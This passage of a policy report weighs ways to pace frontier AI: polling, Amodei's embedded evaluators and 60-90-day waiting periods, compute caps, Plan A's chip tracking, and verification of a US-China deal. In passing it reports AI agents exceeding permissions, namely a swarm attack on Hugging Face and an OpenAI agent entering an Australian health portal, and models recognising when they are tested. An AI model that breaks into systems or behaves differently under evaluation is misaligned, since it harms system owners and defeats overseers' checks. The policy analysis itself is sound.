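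Large majorities also favor safety when surveys ask people to choose between safety and speed. In spring 2025 Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which wants the United States to beat China in technology, so the sponsor's views are unlikely to explain the result. However, rules on safety and data security would slow AI development far less than a pause would.

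A 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, addressed the argument about China more directly. It asked people to choose between a careful, controlled approach and moving as fast as possible "to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI". Three-quarters of Democrats and three-quarters of Republicans chose the careful approach. But the question described that approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so someone who feared China could have chosen it for that reason.

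Neither poll included the hardest question, whether the United States should slow down if China would then take the lead. Pollsters could usefully ask half of their respondents that question and ask the other half whether the United States and China should slow down together under inspection. The difference between the answers would show how much support for slowing down depends on China doing the same.

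### Chinese opinion and political feasibility

Chinese polls are hard to compare with these. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. The survey was online, and its Chinese respondents were more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. Some may also have been reluctant to criticise a technology their government promotes. Liking AI products does not mean wanting a race to superintelligence, and public opinion probably matters less to Chinese leaders because they do not have to win elections.

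Polls suggest that a US president who proposed a slowdown would start with public support. Many people also seem to care about the issue, judging by the November 2026 exit poll. But support might shrink once opponents said China was catching up, or once people began to lose jobs and savings because of a limit on compute.

An agreement with China would also have to outlast the president who signed it. In Intelligence Rising, agreements often broke down after the American presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. That may reflect the players' own politics, but a new president can quickly undo a predecessor's policy, as Trump did when he revoked Biden's order on AI safety. A treaty or a law would be harder to reverse than an order, but it would need support from both parties. The Gallup and AI Policy Institute results suggest such support is possible, at least for caution in general.

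Public support can make a policy possible, but it doesn't show that the policy is wise. Most voters know no more than officials do about whether China would cheat or whether a superintelligence would stay under control. During the Cold War, many Americans believed in a missile gap that favored the Soviet Union, when the United States was actually ahead.

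## Ways to slow the most dangerous work and keep economic strength

In polls, Americans favour caution, but that could mean anything from an extra week of testing to a permanent ban. The detailed proposals mostly aim to slow the same few kinds of work: using AI to build better AI, training the largest new models, and letting powerful systems act for long periods without supervision.

Proposals to slow the most dangerous work would mostly not restrict the work that earns money today. Firms could keep buying and installing the models already on sale. Developers of narrower tools, such as programs for designing drugs or air defences, could also continue their work, although some would have to wait longer for a better general model to build on. Some work would speed up. Amodei wants stronger protection against theft and distillation and tighter limits on China's access to chips and chip-making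 machines, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Other proposals would let companies keep building data centres and limit only what they do in them.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently. Studying them to make later models safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He also fears that by some time in 2027 a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

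His first step is to put outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished products and how it trains its models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks similarly. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

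Embedded evaluators cost little and don't slow the work by themselves, but they make it possible to check other promises. While the arrangement is voluntary, though, the company decides what the evaluators may publish, and Anthropic has already removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A company could also pick a lenient evaluator. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an Anthropic proposal to prevent this by rating evaluators and assigning them to companies.

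The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on how fast they develop AI, with the government's help where antitrust law prevents such agreements. The third is to seek agreement with China and other authoritarian countries on terms that can be verified.

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law to enforce much of this. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarises its five parts:

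- Companies would assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Every frontier company would have embedded evaluators.
- A powerful new model would have to wait, possibly 60 to 90 days, before it could help develop its successor.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

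### How a waiting period would work

The waiting period is the most original part because it applies directly to the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It would give people time to study a new model before that model influenced the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to its own frontier models, with an exemption for safety research.

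To see why the length of the wait matters, suppose a company's existing model could build the next one in 180 days. A newly trained model works faster, but the company has to use the old one until the new one's wait is over.

| Speed of the new model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the old model's | 90 days | 97 days | 120 days | 135 days |
| Ten times the old model's | 18 days | 31 days | 72 days | 99 days |

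The rule has little effect while AI helps only modestly with research, but a large effect once AI could take over the research. If each model helps build the next, a 90-day wait would limit developers to about four successive models a year. Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow 26, which might still be far too fast for anyone to follow.

A company could evade the rule by describing capability research as safety research, since the two overlap. It could also train one much bigger model instead of making several small improvements. Only someone inside the company could see whether staff were following the rule, so the waiting period depends on the embedded evaluators.

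thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the whole approach assumes careful management and moderate caution can make the danger acceptable. If researchers do not know how to control a superintelligence at all, 90 days between models will not be enough. The agency's power to extend the wait answers this only if officials would really use it against companies worth trillions of dollars.

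Others distrust the source of the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares, and argues that the industry should not police itself. Freedom Bunker reports a blunter criticism from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video company Argil: large companies can afford many lawyers, so they would write the rules and shut out newcomers. Audits and reports would burden small firms more, but the waiting period might burden the leading firms more. If the law copied Anthropic's own rule, the wait would apply only to models that advance the frontier, and a company that was catching up could use its new models at once.

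### Limits on compute and delayed release

A limit on compute would slow frontier development more directly. The government could cap the size of a training run or, as in Gan's model, the compute each company may use to make its models more capable. Cloud providers and chipmakers know who has the most chips, so an American agency could enforce either cap without assessing how capable any model is.

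The second kind of cap fits well with Parrack's argument that America's real advantage is its much larger supply of compute. Companies could keep building data centres and use the extra chips to serve customers. The country would earn money from this and could return to frontier training if China refused to slow down. But a company can move chips from customers to training quickly, so an agency would have to monitor how companies used their chips. Chinese officials might also see a growing stock of American chips as preparation for a sprint in frontier training.

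A fixed cap on training compute would weaken as training methods improved. If developers needed only a third as much compute each year to reach a given ability, then after two years the cap would permit models that would originally have needed nine times the capped amount. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's framework would therefore have its compute thresholds reviewed every year and eventually replaced with thresholds based on what models can do. Those thresholds would require trustworthy tests, which are harder to build when models recognise that they are being tested.

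Elon Musk doubts that research will slow, but he says companies could take the milder step of withholding new capabilities from the public, Outlook India reports. A company can do this alone, and Anthropic has put new frontier releases on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse. Waiting would mainly cost a company sales. It would help most against criminals and people who copy a model by training on its outputs, since both need access to the product. It would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from OpenAI's internal tests, and it would not slow automated research.

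### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, published a much more ambitious design called *AI 2040*, or Plan A. In this scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. It would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The group recommends this plan but does not predict that it will happen.

*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) gives a timetable in which AI keeps growing quickly in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s, both countries pause at models about as capable as human geniuses, and researchers use those models to work out how to make stronger ones safe. The countries then deploy millions of the genius-level systems. This would give the economy very capable AI long before 2040 but delay the benefits of superintelligence by ten years.

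The United States and China would enforce the agreement jointly by tracking chips and monitoring data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author helped write the scenario, explains why it depends on China. In the scenario, analysts repeatedly tell American leaders that China will continue if the United States slows alone, so Washington cannot control the situation until the race ends.

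*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that the length of a slowdown matters less than how much safety work gets done and what share of their resources developers can devote to it. Two years with half of all research devoted to safety would provide a full year of safety work, while four years with a tenth would provide less than five months. A delay that leaves companies without the money or time for safety work could therefore achieve little.

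The same essay says the plan could fail if somebody ran a secret project or if the agreement collapsed, and it considers collapse the larger and more neglected danger. If the two countries fell out in 2035, they would begin racing again with far more chips than they have now and with genius-level models to help. The essay therefore recommends acting in advance to make compute easier to restrict if the deal fails, an idea it calls "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country would have to accept that its most valuable data centres were vulnerable, which would be hard for governments that do not trust each other.

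The timetable is also tight. The plan's checking technology would take one or two years to develop, so work on it would have to begin by about 2028 for it to be ready before 2030. The plan also assumes it will be about ten years before developers can build powerful AI on computers too small or scattered to track, which is no longer than the planned delay.

### A moratorium

The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to pause advanced AI development and says the pause cannot wait until 2027.

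Some people who build AI share part of their worry. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He asks researchers to change course but does not propose a ban.

Nobody can test whether a model is superintelligent before it exists, so a government would have to enforce a ban on superintelligence through limits on compute or methods, set far enough below the danger to leave a margin. A limit that is too low would also stop useful models, but one that is too high might take effect too late. An American law would bind only companies under American jurisdiction. Supporters of an international treaty accept that it would cost industry and investors money, give up the American lead and delay some benefits, but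 they think racing is worse.

Amodei rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that developers can build AI safely and that authoritarian countries must not build it first. The second reason is an objection only to a ban that China could break unnoticed.

### Whether anyone can draw the line

The most practical objection to all these designs is that the same general model can do both the dangerous work and the commercial work. A coding agent that can repair a bank's software can use the same skill to improve AI, and coding is a large part of what customers pay for. A rule against models that can do AI research would therefore forbid some of the industry's best products.

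The government can regulate what a company does with a model without having to divide capabilities into useful and dangerous ones. Under a waiting period, a software firm could use a coding agent before the laboratory that built it could use it to design a successor. A small firm might use the same agent for AI research, but it could not train a frontier model without a huge supply of compute. When OpenAI tested its models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, it found that permissions also matter.

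This answer fails for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards, ignore the waiting period and give it any permissions. The government would still have to judge a model's capabilities to decide whether it was too dangerous to publish. Narrower military tools built on general models have the same problem. Rules about use can still slow research inside a few closely watched companies.

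### What an agreement would have to verify

A treaty with China would need checks on several things, and some are far easier to see than others.

| What to check | Methods available now | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Factory and export records, audits of known sites | Smuggled chips and undeclared factories |
| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, visits | Small or disguised sites, and what the computers are doing |
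| Training runs | Company records, embedded evaluators | False records and runs kept from the evaluators |
| Use of AI for AI research | Embedded evaluators | Work done out of their sight |

Chips are the best place to start because so few companies can make the most advanced ones. Plan A would track 98.5 percent of them by keeping them at audited locations called "whitesites". The remaining 1.5 percent could still be dangerous. If the largest permitted training run used 5 percent of the world's AI chips for three months, a secret project with all the untracked chips could do as much computing in ten months. Inspectors would have to find most of those chips, or detect the project some other way, within that time.

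Inspectors could check a training run by requiring the developer to save copies of the model during training, then rerunning the training from a randomly chosen copy to see whether the result matches the next one. This would catch a false record of a known run but would not detect a run at a site the inspectors did not know about.

The limits that cost the economy least are often the hardest to verify. A cap on total compute, which outsiders can check by counting chips, costs much more than a waiting period. To verify a waiting period, China and the United States would each have to let foreigners watch their engineers at work, and inspectors with that much access could steal the methods or the model. *Five counterintuitive insights* argues that a well-designed verification system could provide a great deal of both security and openness, but nobody has tried one between rivals.

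Controls built into the chips might reduce the need for on-site inspections. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that even a national AGI project include a team working on such controls and on common standards with other countries. China would have little reason to trust a control designed only by Americans, so the international work matters as much as the engineering.

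Critics of Plan A say that tracking chips would lead to an "Orwellian dystopia". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that people in Silicon Valley tend to treat ordinary regulation as though only a world dictatorship could enforce it. A register of specialised chips in large data centres need not record what anyone does on a laptop. The register would become more intrusive if ordinary computers could eventually train dangerous models, which is another reason the ten-year window matters.

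### What the US-China dialogue has produced

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue shortly before Xi's September visit to Washington. At the summit, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The two official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one calls the subject "Super Intelligence". Neither text limits development.

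Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that for a channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then need technical staff to handle calls and a threshold for when to notify each other. One likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into a website in the other country. Australia says an OpenAI agent has already got into one of its government health data portals. If something similar happened to China, Washington would need a quick and believable way to say that nobody had ordered it.

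Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. VOA reports that no written statement included this agreement. Neither government has said how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The governments also have not defined a major action or said how much a person must do to count as involved.

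Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, joking that superintelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. By early December, the dialogue had produced a promise of a hotline, an oral understanding about weapons and an intention to agree on more, none of which slows frontier development.

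A hotline could still be useful, most of all in a crisis like the one in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, where officials could not tell a rogue AI from a Chinese attack. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to work at the National Security Council, thinks talks can help each side understand the risks, but that the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He says China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of Brookings calls an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

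### Who wants to slow down, and who refuses

In an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies have asked governments to pace frontier AI development. The letter matters because its signatories see unreleased models and would lose money if their companies lost value, though they may also overestimate the technology they build. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress examined the letter's claims and found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues then propose measures meant to be worthwhile even for people who are unsure about a slowdown.

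Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all supported Amodei's September essay. Public support has not slowed every company. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, though it must have trained at least some of them earlier.

The White House has two main reasons for refusing. According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, Trump wants to win the race with China and has said he would accept "reasonable" rules, but not rules that destroy trillions of dollars in value. Bessent says AI attacks come from Chinese models and the best defense is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. His is a poor argument against a waiting period, because a waiting period would restrict only how a model helps to build the next one.

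China's state media are hostile for a different reason. Alberto reports that the Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. The accusation is somewhat plausible because the plan includes tighter export controls as well as an offer of cooperation. Beijing could distrust the plan for the same reasons that Moscow may have distrusted Baruch's.

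Congress may be more receptive after Democrats take control in January. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democratic leaders want a bill but expect little help from Trump.

### Acting alone and acting together

The United States could adopt some of these measures now, without China's agreement. Embedded evaluators, incident reports and better protection against theft hardly slow development, and they would be useful in either a race or a slowdown. A short waiting period is also practical unilaterally, since it adds only days as long as humans still do some of the AI research.

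Longer delays would use up more of the American lead over China. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei calls this "very substantial", because American laboratories are seldom more than a few months apart. If every American company did the same and China kept going, six weeks would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead. The United States could do that once or twice, but not every few months unless slowing also deprived China of models to copy or export controls lengthened the lead.

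A moratorium or a pause lasting years therefore needs China's participation. Once AI does most of the research, a 90-day wait needs it too, because the wait would then make the time between models several times longer, as the table above shows. Joint action has a larger benefit than acting alone, but it could also fail in worse ways. Either country could run secret projects, inspectors could steal information, or the agreement could collapse and restart the race with better technology on both sides.

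Washington could tie its own restraint to China's by making it temporary. Congress might, for example, require a 60-day wait for one year and renew the requirement only if American intelligence found no Chinese crash programme and Beijing had begun to accept checks. This would give China a reason to respond and limit the time the United States lost if China did not. The offer would be more believable if evaluators had already spent that year inside American companies, because Chinese officials have at least as much reason to doubt American promises as Americans have to doubt Chinese ones.
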